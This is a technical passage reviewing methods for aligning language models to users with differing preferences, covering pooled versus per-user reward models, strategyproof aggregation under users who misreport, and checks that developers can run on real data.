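Their main theorem concerns the alignment gap. This is how much worse the pooled policy is for group u than the policy that would suit the group best, after subtracting a KL penalty of strength 1/η. Their proof supports the bound

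gap_u ≥ λη²·m_u²(1 − q_u)² / (64·c·L²)

where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the features and c limits how steeply log-probabilities can change. The printed theorem leaves out both squares. If m_u(1 − q_u) is 0.1, this makes the bound ten times too large.

Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result for training on a single reward, but they compare the resulting policy with one made for a single group alone. When groups want different things, any single policy, including the one their own method trains, falls short of that standard for at least one group. The theorem is therefore better evidence of what is lost by serving everybody with one policy than of what is lost by pooling their comparisons.

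Their method learns the groups from the data with a form of the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. As in Park and colleagues' clustering, it assigns each user to the best-fitting group, refits each group's reward model, and repeats. It doesn't need group labels, but it needs a record of which answers came from the same user. To train the policy, it repeatedly finds the group with the lowest current value and takes a step to improve the policy for that group.

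In the main experiment, GPT-4 simulated users from two groups. One group wanted answers that a schoolchild could follow, and the other wanted answers that only a PhD student in the field could follow. With 30 training users from each group, the algorithm assigned every user to the correct group after four rounds. The table compares the resulting policy, based on the 7-billion-parameter model Tulu2, with policies trained on pooled data. Accuracy is the share of a group's held-out choices that the reward model predicted correctly. The win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers to the base model's when judging by the group's stated preference.

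| Training | Accuracy, first group | Accuracy, second group | Win rate, first group | Win rate, second group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Pooled, 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| Pooled, 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| Pooled, 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| MaxMin | – | – | 57.5% | 60.0% |

The accuracy figures show that the minority loses out, since at 10:1 the pooled reward model predicts the second group's choices less accurately than a coin flip would. The win rates are weaker evidence because they come from 50 prompts, which gives each a standard error of about 7 percentage points. MaxMin was also trained on equal numbers from both groups, so the fair comparison is with 1:1 pooling. In that comparison, MaxMin's win rate was 0.8 to 8 points higher for both groups in each of three pairs of groups.

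### A few answers from each user

Grouping users this way requires a reasonable number of answers from each one, but many datasets have very few. A January 2024 dataset from the leaderboard site LM Arena contained 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) study how many answers are needed when each user compares a single pair n times (they write d for n). They let users' rewards differ in any way but assume that repeated answers are independent draws from the BTL model.

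If a user picks A with probability p, any particular sequence of n answers containing w picks of A has probability p^w(1 − p)^(n−w), which is a polynomial in p of degree n. Even with unlimited users, n answers from each therefore determine only the averages of p, p², …, pⁿ across the population. One answer per user gives the overall share of votes for A, and a second also shows how much users vary. In the three-user example, users pick A twice in a row 35% of the time, compared with 21% if everyone preferred B by 0.18, so a second answer distinguishes these two populations.

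But other pairs of populations have the same first two averages and different winners. To find the winner, one needs the average of log(p/(1 − p)), which is an infinite series:

log(p/(1 − p)) = ∑_k (p^k − (1 − p)^k)/k, for k = 1, 2, 3, …

The k-th term involves the chance of picking A k times in a row, minus the chance of picking B k times in a row. With n answers per user, we can estimate the first n terms without bias. In the example, the sum of the first n terms favours B up to n = 10 and A from n = 11. Eleven answers are far too few to estimate user 1's gap of 6, but the errors cancel when we average over many users.

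Aiyer and Shao prove that if average utilities differ by at least ε, on the order of log(1/ε) answers per user are necessary and sufficient. The obvious method, which estimates each user's gap within its permitted range and averages the results, needs on the order of 1/ε² answers per user. If a user's true gap is at the top of the range, the estimate can be too low but never too high, and averaging over more users does not remove this bias. Their randomised method uses a constant number of answers per user on average, but occasionally needs the full log(1/ε).

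The constant multiplying the logarithm depends heavily on β. At β = 6, the proven bound on the bias of the truncated series shrinks by only about 0.25% with each extra answer. The independence assumption is also hard to satisfy, since someone who sees the same two responses eleven times will probably remember what they picked before.

### Other information that helps

Shirali and colleagues consider what developers can do with only part of each user's record of answers. Two answers from the same person are enough to estimate how much users' gaps vary, and developers can use this estimate to correct the pooled model. The correction is approximate and works best when disagreement is mild. In the three-user example, average gaps of −1.2, −0.5 and 1.7 all satisfy the corrected equation, so the equation doesn't determine which response is better.

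When every type of user answers each pair, an exact method is to keep only the pairs on which all types agree. For any BTL user, the odds of picking A are e raised to the reward gap, so the odds that a unanimous vote favours A are e raised to the sum of the gaps. In the example, the sum is 3, and A wins 95% of unanimous votes. But the three users agree only 3.5% of the time, so the method discards 96.5% of the data. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, no consistent loss function that trains the policy directly on such votes can use the pairs on which types disagree. Fitting a reward model for each type and averaging the models uses all the data.

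In one test, a version of Llama-3-8B learned from three simulated types of users who preferred texts of different lengths. Training on unanimous votes raised the reward model's agreement with the true average reward from 89.6% to 93.9%.

Group membership can also make up for missing identities. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) uses one comparison from each user, together with the groups that user belongs to. The resulting policy can answer different groups differently. It achieves the best possible distortion, D(β), in every group at once, even when groups overlap. If nearly all of a group's members share a favourite response that the policy is free to give, the group's distortion approaches 1. On people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-off group's distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning.

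### The case for pooling

Pooling needs far fewer answers from each person than fitting a separate model for each user. The explicit bound for 4,096 features required about 9.8 million comparisons from one user. If users agree, 980,000 people can supply them by answering ten questions each, but ten answers are far too few to fit 4,096 weights for each person separately. Splitting users into groups can also add more error from noise than it removes from bias. When *The Sign Estimator* tested the EM approach on simulated users who answered five questions each, two groups did better than pooling, but three or five groups did worse than two.

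The bias is small when users nearly agree. If their gaps have a small variance V, the pooled gap near a tie is about (1 − V/4) times the average gap, apart from a small term for asymmetry. For example, two users with gaps of 0.7 and −0.3 average 0.2, and the pooled model estimates 0.19. Asymmetry can still reverse the order of two responses, but only when the average gap is near zero. If one user in five has a gap 1 above the average and the others are 0.25 below it, the pooled model picks the wrong response only when the average gap is less than about 0.015, so little is lost.

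Pooling also limits how much any one person can sway the result. Averaging the fitted rewards, by contrast, gives user 1 four times the influence of either other user on this pair, even if that user's gap of 6 only reflects more consistent answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Privacy is another reason to pool comparisons. A record of one person's choices across hundreds of prompts can reveal a good deal about their opinions, even without a name attached. Some of the methods above don't need such a long record. Repeated comparisons, for instance, only require knowing that a short run of answers came from the same person.

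A developer with only pooled data can look for signs of disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues fit a distribution of rewards to each response instead of a single number, then calculate the share of total variation that comes from differences between responses. In one version of their model, this share was 0.89 on comparisons judged for helpfulness, 0.77 on comparisons judged for harmlessness, and 0.53 on the two combined. But Shirali and colleagues prove that standard estimators cannot reliably recover the variance of users' gaps from anonymous answers. A low share is therefore a reason to start recording which user gave each answer, but users may still disagree when the share is high.

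## When users misreport their preferences

The guarantees so far assume that users answer according to their true rewards, but a user who knows how the developer combines the answers may do better by lying. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) therefore treats data collection as a problem of designing incentives and aggregation rules that withstand manipulation.

In an example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, response A has the features (1/2, 1/2) and response B has (3/4, 0). User 1 has weights (1, 0) and user 2 has (0, 1). A gives both users a reward of 0.5, while B gives user 1 0.75 and user 2 0, so A has the higher average. If user 1 instead answers every comparison as if their weights were (1, −1), pretending to dislike the second feature, their fitted reward for A drops to 0 and B has the higher average, 0.375 to 0.25. User 1 then gets 0.75 instead of 0.5. The same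 lie also makes B win under the lowest-reward rule if user 2's weights are (1/2, 1/2).

A method is strategyproof if no user can gain by lying, whatever the others answer. One way to achieve this is to charge users for their influence. Another is to choose a rule under which lies have little effect.

### Charging users for their influence

Park and colleagues study lying by users who report a probability for each answer instead of comparing answers. Under minimum pooling, the rule takes the lowest probability that any user gives each answer, then rescales these to add up to 1. For example, suppose one user's true opinion of two answers is (0.6, 0.4) and everyone else's is (0.2, 0.8). If everyone reports honestly, the lowest probabilities are (0.2, 0.4), which rescale to (1/3, 2/3).

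| First user's report | Lowest probabilities | Pooled result |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.4), honest | (0.2, 0.4) | (1/3, 2/3) |
| (13/15, 2/15), false | (3/15, 2/15) | (0.6, 0.4) |

The lie moves the result exactly to the first user's true opinion, however many opponents there are. If the first user is honest, any one of the others can lie by reporting (0.1, 0.9), which moves the result to (0.2, 0.8). If both sides keep adjusting their reports, the lowest probabilities shrink towards zero and no longer describe anyone's opinion.

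The remedy adapts the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism from auction theory, which charges each participant for the harm they cause to others. Let d(P_i, p) measure how far a result p is from user i's reported opinion P_i. The rule picks the result p̂ with the smallest total distance from all the reports, and user i pays

c_i = ∑_{j≠i} d(P_j, p̂) − min_p ∑_{j≠i} d(P_j, p)

This charge is the extra distance that user i's report imposes on everyone else. Its second sum does not depend on user i's report, so user i's own distance plus the charge is smallest when the result minimises the total distance from their true opinion and the others' reports. The rule chooses that result if user i reports honestly.

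For example, suppose two users hold the opinions above, pooling takes the average, and the distance is the KL divergence. If the first user reports honestly, the result is (0.4, 0.6). The user's distance from it is 0.08 and the charge is 0.09, for a total cost of 0.17. By reporting (1, 0), the user could move the result to (0.6, 0.4) and reduce the distance to zero, but the charge, and therefore the total cost, would be 0.33.

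Park and colleagues prove that honesty is always a best response under these charges, and that the result minimises the users' total distance. They also show that for every finite α, a suitable distance makes their pooling rule the one that the mechanism uses. Minimum pooling is only a limit of these cases. (At α = 0 one has to reverse the KL divergence, because the direction they print leads to the average instead of the geometric mean.)

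This guarantee depends on knowing what users care about. The distance changes with α, so choosing a fairer rule also changes the assumption about how users judge results. The charge is also based on the assumption that everyone would pay the same amount to bring the result closer to their opinion. If the first user cared ten times as much about distance, honesty would cost them 0.90 and the lie only 0.33.

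Collecting the charges is also difficult. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could impose them through taxes, or that AI companies could use personalised payments. A company could pay each annotator a flat fee and deduct the charge, since a fee that doesn't depend on the answers leaves the incentives unchanged. *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) adjusts payments in the same way to recover part of its mechanism's costs, but notes that VCG payments generally cannot balance exactly. In the setting of *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024), once the training rule and a user's payment for one possible report are fixed, truthfulness determines the payment for every other report, which leaves little room to lower the charges by restructuring them.

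*Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that work on incentives typically assumes contracted, professional annotators. People who rate responses while using a chatbot aren't paid, so a charge can't be deducted from their fee. The paper's method shows them responses from two models of known relative quality and gives less weight to people who often prefer the weaker model. This can identify careless users, but a careful user who wants to skew the reward model could pass the test.

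### How much damage one lie can do

If users aren't charged, a single lie can eliminate most of a policy's benefit. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove this for the average-welfare version of Zhong and colleagues' pessimistic algorithm. In one instance of their construction, ten users care only about feature 1, with a weight of 0.1 each. An eleventh user cares only about feature 2, with a weight of 1, and nobody cares about feature 3.

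| Response | Features | True total reward | Total after the lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.99, 0, 0) | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| B | (0, 0.1, 0.995) | 0.10 | 0.995 |

The eleventh user falsely claims to care only about feature 3, with a weight of 1. B now appears slightly better than A, so the algorithm chooses B even with unlimited data. The eleventh user gains 0.1, while the group loses 90% of its reward. Making B's second feature smaller can bring that loss arbitrarily close to 100%.

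In their NeurIPS 2025 abstract, Kleine Buening and colleagues call the possible misalignment "arbitrarily large", which is true of this share. In absolute terms, the loss in the proof is nearly BL, where B limits the length of the weights and L the length of the features. But that is the loss in the sum of the users' rewards. The paper defines welfare as their average, which falls by only about BL/N, where N is the number of users. With accurate estimates, one liar can never reduce the average by more than 4BL/N, because a false report changes only one of the N weight vectors. The lie in the example succeeds because the other ten users have weak preferences.

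Under the lowest-reward rule, a user who claims to get almost no reward from any response except their favourite can often decide the outcome alone, however many other users there are.

### Why strategyproof methods can perform badly

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, with N users and rewards between 0 and 1, any strategyproof method loses at least (N − 1)/N in average reward in the worst case. With 100 users this bound is 0.99, and collecting more comparisons does not reduce it.

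The proof treats a learning problem as an election. It uses one prompt with many responses and gives each response its own feature, so users can rank the responses in any order. Each user gets a reward of 1 from their favourite, slightly less than 1 from their second choice and almost nothing from the rest. A deterministic learning method then acts as a voting rule that takes rankings and returns a winner. By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, a strategyproof voting rule with at least three possible winners must always choose one particular voter's favourite among them.

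Suppose this voter ranks A first and B second, while everyone else ranks B first and A last. The rule picks A, which gives an average reward of 1/N, although B would give nearly 1. Limiting the rule to two possible winners doesn't help, because every user might get almost nothing from either.

The argument is less secure for policies that randomise. It depends on every strategyproof rule being a lottery over rules that follow one voter and rules that choose between two fixed responses. But drawing a user at random and tossing a coin between that user's two favourite responses is also strategyproof, since nobody would gain by naming a false pair. In the paper's hard case, users have different favourites but share a second choice, so this rule achieves an average of about 1/2 instead of 1/N. The rule fails when the shared response is a close third on everyone's list, so the conclusion may still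 hold. A complete proof would be difficult, since explicitly describing all strategyproof rules for people who maximise expected reward is a long-standing open problem, according to Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*.

The impossibility result requires at least three responses to a prompt. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that when a model always chooses between two responses, settling each choice by a vote is strategyproof. A vote records only which response a user prefers, so exaggeration has no effect. But because a majority vote ignores how strongly users feel, it still picks the wrong response in the previous section's three-user example.

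Another strategyproof option is to follow a randomly drawn user on each question. A single model that randomises its answers can match the resulting average rewards exactly or arbitrarily closely. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this method can achieve an arbitrarily small share of the best possible welfare when a few people care intensely and the majority barely cares. They did not find this pattern in their data on kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot responses and trolley problems.

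### The median method

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that is approximately strategyproof under an additional assumption about the available policies. It has three steps:

1. Fit each user's weights separately and build a confidence set around each fit.
2. For any choice of one weight vector from each user's set, take the median across users of each weight.
3. Choose the policy with the highest value under the least favourable of these median vectors.

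A median limits what exaggeration can achieve. Suppose five users' weights on brevity are −0.8, −0.5, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. The average is 0.08 and the median is 0.2. If the second user claims −1 instead of −0.5, the average becomes −0.02, so an averaging method would start to avoid brevity. The median stays at 0.2. This user could change the median only by claiming a weight above 0.2, which would raise it when they want it lower.

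This keeps users honest about each weight separately, but a policy may have to trade one feature against another. Suppose response A is brief, response C is detailed, and no response is both.

| User | Weight on brevity | Weight on detail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Median | 0.6 | 0.8 |

C wins under the median weights, although user 1 prefers A. If user 1 claims a weight of 1 on brevity, the median weight for brevity rises to 0.9 and A wins.

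To prevent users from gaining by lying, the method assumes that the average feature vectors of all possible policies form a hyperrectangle, a box with any number of dimensions, so a policy can set each feature anywhere in its range without affecting the others. If the weights are known, the best policy sets a feature to its maximum when the users' median weight is positive and to its minimum when it is negative. Only the sign of the median matters, so with an odd number of users, a majority vote decides each feature and no user can gain by lying.

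The assumption is hard to satisfy. A box with 20 dimensions has about a million corners, and with a single prompt, each corner needs its own response. Using many prompts makes the assumption easier to satisfy, but features such as brevity and detail would still have to vary independently.

#### What a liar can still gain

When the developer has to estimate the weights, the bound on user i's gain from lying is

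gain_i ≤ const · C_all,i · √((d + log(N/δ))/n), where C_all,i = max_π ‖φ̄(π)‖_Σᵢ⁻¹

with probability at least 1 − δ. The gain comes from estimation errors. Suppose a user's true weight on brevity is 0.05 and the fitted weight has a standard error of 0.2. Honest answers then produce an estimate with the wrong sign about 40% of the time. Answering as if the weight were 1 almost guarantees the right sign. The advantage is small because a user with a weight of 0.05 has little at stake, and it shrinks as honest estimates improve.

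The coefficient C_all,i is large if user i's comparisons give little information about even one possible policy. The bounds for honest users need good coverage only of the best policy, but here the other users may report anything, and their reports could lead to any policy. For example, suppose two features usually rise and fall together in a user's comparisons, so that their differences have variance 1 and correlation 0.9. The coverage coefficient is 1.03 for a policy that sets both features to 1, but 4.47 for one that sets them to 1 and −1. Even if the first policy is best, the guarantee has to use 4.47.

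Kleine Buening and colleagues note that a weaker guarantee would avoid this. If honesty only has to be approximately the best response when everyone else is honest, it is enough for the data to cover the policy that results from honest answers.

The proof also treats the features separately after it introduces the confidence sets. But an ellipsoid links the features, so a false claim about one can change the least favourable weight on another. A user can therefore sometimes gain a little by misreporting even if the developer knows that user's weights exactly, so the bound should also depend on the other users' coverage.

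#### How much reward the policy loses

For honest users, the bound on the median method's loss in average reward is, with probability at least 1 − δ,

SubOpt(π̂) ≤ const · √(d log(N/δ)/N) + const · N · C* · √((d + log(N/δ))/n)

where C* is the coverage coefficient for the best policy. The same bound holds if users follow any weakly dominant strategy, meaning one that is never worse than the alternatives. Such users may exaggerate their weights but have no reason to change the signs.

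The √(d/N) term accounts for the loss from using the median when the goal is to maximise the average. The proof treats users' weights as random draws and relies on their median and average converging as N grows, which requires a distribution whose median equals its mean. Suppose 60% of users have a weight of −0.2 on some feature and 40% have a weight of 0.8. The average is 0.2 but the median is −0.2. If the feature ranges from −1 to 1, the method sets it to −1 instead of 1 and loses 0.4, however many users take part.

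The N√(d/n) term comes from estimation error. To compare the true median with the least favourable one, the proof replaces the users' weight vectors one at a time and adds up N possible changes. This sum is larger than necessary because a median cannot move further than the largest change in any single value. If every user's comparisons test all features equally and independently, applying this to each feature replaces the factor N with at most √d. The published factor of N remains even when all users have identical rewards, although more users should not make the problem harder in that case.

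The table compares these bounds with the one for honest users, using separate fits and the plain average. The calculations use d = 10 and C* = 5, with constants set to 1 and logarithms ignored, and each term must be at most 0.1.

| Method | Bound | Users needed | Comparisons per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, honest users | C*·√(d/n) | Any number | 25,000 |
| Median, published bound | √(d/N) + N·C*·√(d/n) | 1,000 | 25 billion |
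| Median, with √d in place of N | √(d/N) + √d·C*·√(d/n) | 1,000 | 250,000 |

If the set of users is fixed, the average method's loss approaches zero as they answer more questions, but the median method's bound does not fall below the order of √(d/N). Adding users reduces the √(d/N) term but increases the other term in the published bound.

The median method also forgoes a shared representation, which would reduce the data needed, so it has to estimate d separate weights for every user. In a joint fit, one user's false answers can change the shared representation and therefore everyone else's weights. The joint fit also determines the representation only up to a rotation, and rotating the axes can change which vector the coordinate-wise median selects.

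## Checking the method on data

In a simulation, the designer knows the users' true rewards and can measure a policy's loss directly, as Zhong and colleagues do in the 2026 version of their paper. In studies with real people, researchers have mostly tested how well the fitted rewards predict choices.

### A simulation with 24 users

The simulation has three equally likely prompts, nine responses to each and 24 users, with d = 24 and k = 3. The users form three groups of eight. Each group cares about one of the first three features, and its members' weights on that feature are within 5% of 1. The other 21 features affect nobody's reward, but a method without this information still has to estimate weights for them. One response to each prompt serves as a reference, and every comparison is between the reference and another response to the same prompt, which makes 24 different pairs.

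Half the users in each group make n comparisons and the other half make 2n, with n ranging from 150 to 3,000. Zhong and colleagues repeated the experiment 100 times at each n. They compared their own method, which fits the users jointly and then pessimistically maximises Nash welfare, with three baselines that use their estimates without adjusting for uncertainty. One baseline fits each user separately. The other two discard user identities and fit a single reward model, one counting every answer equally and the other giving every user the same total weight.

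Their method had the lowest loss in Nash welfare at every n. The separate fits improved with more data but stayed behind, and both pooled models kept a loss that more comparisons did not remove. The paper plots these losses without giving numbers, but it does give the typical error in predicted reward gaps:

| n | Joint fit | Separate fits | Ratio of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.399 | 0.622 | 2.4 |
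| 3,000 | 0.119 | 0.225 | 3.6 |

The main theorem does not predict this. Ignoring constants, its bound for the joint fit has a numerator of k² + dk² log d / N, which is about 38 here, compared with d = 24 in the bound for separate fits. The bound on the average user's error, which is closer to what the table measures, has a numerator of about 12.5 and favours sharing by a factor of 1.9. Counting unknowns comes closest to the table at n = 3,000, because separate fits estimate 576 weights and the joint fit about 144, a ratio of 4.

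The design favors the joint fit. The groups are equally large, so the diversity condition holds about as well as it can, and the members of a group are so alike that the joint fit can in effect combine eight people's answers. A separate fit has as many weights as there are pairs, so it estimates each reward gap mainly from the answers to that pair, and there are only about six of those answers at n = 150.

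Only the policy based on the joint fit used pessimism, so the comparison of policies changes both the fit and the use of pessimism. A greedy policy based on the joint fit would have separated the two effects, but the paper doesn't report one.

Pessimism also requires a radius for the confidence sets, and the theorem does not specify the constant K in that radius. Zhong and colleagues tried several values and report their final choice as 2.6 in one place and 2.4 in another. With K = 2.4, the sets contained all 24 users' true weights at once in 99.15% of runs. They could check this because they had chosen the true weights themselves, so a developer with real users cannot tune K this way.

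### Which policies the methods favour

We can use the published features and weights to work out which policy each method approaches as n grows. Each of the three groups has a specialist response that it likes far more than any other, and a compromise response gives all three a modest reward. The table leaves out the small differences within groups and the offset C₀ = 8.5 that the simulation adds to every reward.

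| Policy | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average | Who chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group's specialist once, group 1's on the first prompt | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.72 | Nash welfare |
| Each group's specialist once, group 1's on a later prompt | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.69 | Lowest value |
| Group 1's specialist every time | 3.33 | −0.42 | −0.58 | 0.78 | Average |
| Compromise every time | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.67 | Pooled models |

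The pooled models choose the compromise because it beats the reference in 84% of all comparisons, against about 74% for each specialist. Pooled data are therefore enough to identify the compromise here, unlike in the three-response example from the first section. Maximizing Nash welfare instead gives each group its favourite in turn.

The compromise loses only 0.056 in Nash welfare, and the guarantee is far too loose to certify a difference that small. With K = 2.6, the radius R at n = 3,000 is 0.29 and the coverage coefficient C* is 2.8, so the bound 2R·C* is about 1.65, even without the extra factor that Nash welfare requires. The bound would fall to 0.056 at roughly 2.6 million comparisons per user.

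Whether pooling causes any loss depends on the rule. Under the lowest-reward rule, applied to each response separately, the compromise is the best answer to every prompt, so the pooled policy has no loss. Under the average and the lowest value, the compromise loses about twice as much as the Nash policy. This agrees with Zhong and colleagues' finding that their policy beat the pooled one on both measures.

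The two pooled baselines were meant to separate the effect of unequal numbers of answers from the effect of losing identities. They can't do so here because half of each group answers twice as often as the other half, which gives every group the same total weight in both baselines. A second, smaller simulation does show the effect of unequal numbers. It has one prompt, three responses and two users, of whom the second answers twice as often. The method averages the two users' choice probabilities, without estimating rewards, and looks for a policy that no other policy beats in a vote. With equal weights the first response wins by 51% to 49%, but the pooled data favour the second. The identities matter here only for weighting, since pooling with equal weight for each user would also have given the right answer.

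### Predicting real annotators' choices

The tests with real people use a public dataset in which annotators chose between two short summaries of a Reddit post. Park and colleagues selected the five annotators with the most comparisons and trained reward models based on GPT-J 6B and LLaMA 3 8B, two openly available language models. Each annotator contributed 5,373 comparisons for training.

In one version, they froze the whole language model and trained only a final layer for each annotator. This version is closest to the linear theory, which holds the features fixed. In another, they froze the first 70% of the layers and trained the rest, which predicted held-out choices better. With LLaMA 3, training this second version separately for each annotator or for each of two clusters also beat a single pooled model by a statistically significant margin (p < 0.006). But training 30% of a large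 model's layers for one annotator involves far more than k weights, so the result only loosely supports a k-dimensional summary.

Liu and colleagues tested their shared low-rank adaptation on the same task, again with five annotators and 5,373 comparisons each. The shared version predicted 74.65% of held-out choices with LLaMA 3 and 66.93% with GPT-J, compared with 73.25% and 66.13% for what they call the state of the art.

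These gains are small. The test set had 6,190 comparisons, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, although the estimated difference between the methods is somewhat more precise because both were tested on the same comparisons. Liu and colleagues also tried three ways of training their model, and a different one did best for each language model. Picking the best of three after seeing the results tends to exaggerate a gain. The figures are averages over the five annotators, so they do not show whether the predictions for any one annotator got worse.

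Five users are also too few for the theory to show a benefit from sharing. Both language models have 4,096 features in their last layer. With k = 2 and constants ignored, the bound's numerator is about 27,000 for the joint fit and 4,096 for separate fits. The joint fit would need 34 users to match the bound for separate fits.

### From reward models to a single policy

A reward model can predict choices well and still lead to a bad policy, so the whole procedure needs testing too. Park and colleagues ran part of such a test. They trained reward models on three quality ratings of the summaries, treated the ratings as three users, and combined the models with the exponential rule at five settings of α, which ranged from taking the lowest reward to taking the highest. They left out pessimism because of the computation it requires. They published sample outputs but did not measure whether a lower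 α helped the worst-off "user".

Later experiments have more measurements but artificial users. Lee and colleagues used PersonalLLM, a benchmark in which ten reward models take the place of people and score responses from eight language models. They had 9,402 prompts for training and 1,000 for testing. Their method lost less reward than the baselines at the ranks they tried. However, they built the true reward parameters to have low rank and generated the answers from the BTL model, so they did not test the method when either assumption fails.

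In their test with three simulated types of user, Shirali and colleagues also fine-tuned a single policy for the average reward, using five random seeds. They evaluated the policy only by how its implied reward function ranked pairs of texts, not by the text it wrote.

*SharedRep-RLHF* comes closest to a full test. It trains one policy for the worst-off group on three tasks: writing film reviews with a given sentiment, mathematical reasoning and single-turn dialogue. In the review task, the majority wants positive reviews and a constructed minority wants concise ones. Under MaxMin-RLHF, which fits each group separately, the minority's scores fell as its share of the data shrank, and that share had to be about 20% for its scores to come close to the majority's. Learning a shared representation raised the win rate by up to 20%.

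The theory *SharedRep-RLHF* offers for this improvement is too strong. In the paper's analysis, the error in each group's reward parameters shrinks as the whole dataset grows, however few comparisons the group itself made. If that were true, one could learn the preferences of a group that had made no comparisons at all. Other groups' data can reveal which features matter to people in general, but learning how a group weighs those features requires comparisons from that group.

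None of these experiments fits rewards to identified real people, combines those rewards by an explicit rule, and then trains one language model on the combined reward. The 2022 study of agreement among people with diverse preferences used real people's ratings, but only to choose among finished texts.

### How many questions people answer

The guarantees require n to be well above d for every user. The table shows how far short public datasets fall when d = 4,096.

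| Dataset | People | Comparisons per person |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, five most active annotators | 5 | 5,373 |
| Community Alignment, 2025 | About 3,000 | About 60 |
| PRISM, 2024 | 1,500 | A few dozen |
| LM Arena votes, January 2024 | 90,000 | Fewer than 3 |

Community Alignment and PRISM both record who gave each answer and include people from several countries. In PRISM, people scored the responses in about 8,000 conversations with language models, and one can turn these scores into pairwise comparisons.

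Even the five most active annotators made far too few comparisons to meet the proofs' requirement that each user's sample covariance be within about 10% of the population covariance in every direction. For independent features with equal variance, the eigenvalues of the sample covariance range from (1 − √(d/n))² to (1 + √(d/n))² times the true value. At n = 5,373, these factors are 0.016 and 3.5. Bringing them within 10% of 1 takes about 420 comparisons per feature, or 1.7 million per person.

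There are two ways to get closer with existing data. One is to treat groups as users. Dividing the comparisons in Community Alignment among 20 groups would give each about 10,000, or 2.4 times d, but would ignore disagreement within each group. The other is to use fewer features. With 60 comparisons per person and the ten most important combinations of the 4,096 features, n is six times d, the same ratio as in the smallest sample of the simulation. However, the model then cannot represent any taste outside those ten combinations.

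### Checks for a developer

A developer cannot tell from the published bounds whether a particular dataset is large enough, and so has to look for signs of trouble in the fitted rewards and in the policy. The following five checks can be done without knowing the true rewards.

#### Held-out accuracy for each user

Holding out some of each user's comparisons makes it possible to test whether the fitted rewards predict them more often than a pooled model does. The method is failing if average accuracy rises while accuracy for some users falls below the pooled model's, or below 50%, as it did for the minority group in the pooled MaxMin-RLHF runs. With 50 held-out comparisons, one user's accuracy has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, so for small samples it is better to measure accuracy across groups of users.

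A reward model's accuracy for a user may be low only because the user's answers are noisy. Asking some questions twice shows how noisy they are. If the two answers are independent and match with frequency q, no model can be right more often than (1 + √(2q − 1))/2. A user whose answers match 68% of the time is at most 80% predictable, so a reward model that scores 74% for this user is doing fairly well.

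#### Small eigenvalues

One check is to compute the eigenvalues of each user's Σ. If n is below d, at least d − n of them are exactly zero. With 60 comparisons and 4,096 features, the user's answers give no information about at least 4,036 directions. These zeros do no harm if the responses under consideration hardly differ in those directions. Refitting with ridge penalties of different strengths can test this. If the held-out accuracy barely changes but the responses ranked highest for the user do, the penalty is determining that ranking.

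#### The spread of users' parameters

The joint fit needs users who differ in all k directions of the summary. The singular values of the fitted weight matrix measure this, but noise inflates them, and separate fits to noisy data look diverse even when all users agree. One can test for this by splitting each user's comparisons in half at random, fitting the model to each half, and comparing the two k-dimensional subspaces. A direction that appears in only one half is probably noise, which means k is too large. It may also be a real taste that very few users have, in which case the remedy is to recruit more such users and keep k unchanged.

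#### Coverage of the final policy

For each user, calculate the coverage coefficient of the trained policy relative to the starting model:

c_i = ‖φ̄(π̂) − φ̄(ref)‖_Σᵢ⁻¹

This measures how well user i's comparisons support the claim that the new policy is better for them than the starting model. The standard error of the predicted gain is roughly c_i/√(0.2n). With c_i = 5 and n = 60, it is about 1.4, so a predicted gain of 0.5 for that user can't be distinguished from zero. If the rule combines rewards for each response, the same calculation applies to each prompt separately.

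The formula still relies on the linear model being right. A more direct test is to have users compare the trained policy's responses with those of the starting model. If the fitted rewards predict that a group will prefer the new responses 70% of the time, but the group prefers them in only 52 of 100 comparisons, the policy has probably been trained to produce responses whose rewards the reward model overestimates.

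#### Other zero points and other rules

The last check is to change the conventions that the data cannot determine and see whether the best policy changes. In the simulation, any offset C₀ above about 4.75 satisfies the theory's condition. With the users' true rewards and C₀ = 8.5, the best policy for Nash welfare uses each group's specialist on one of the three prompts. With C₀ = 20, it uses group 1's specialist on two prompts. With C₀ = 50, it uses group 1's specialist on all three, and the other two groups get negative rewards before the offset is added.

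For a language model, this check can be run without training a new policy each time. One can generate, say, 20 responses to each of several hundred prompts, score them all with every user's fitted rewards, and count how many prompts get a different winning response when the reference response, the value of α or the order of aggregation changes. If few winners change, the choice of convention matters little for this population. If many change, more comparisons of the same kind will not show which convention to use, and whoever is responsible for the rule needs to see what each version would give each group.
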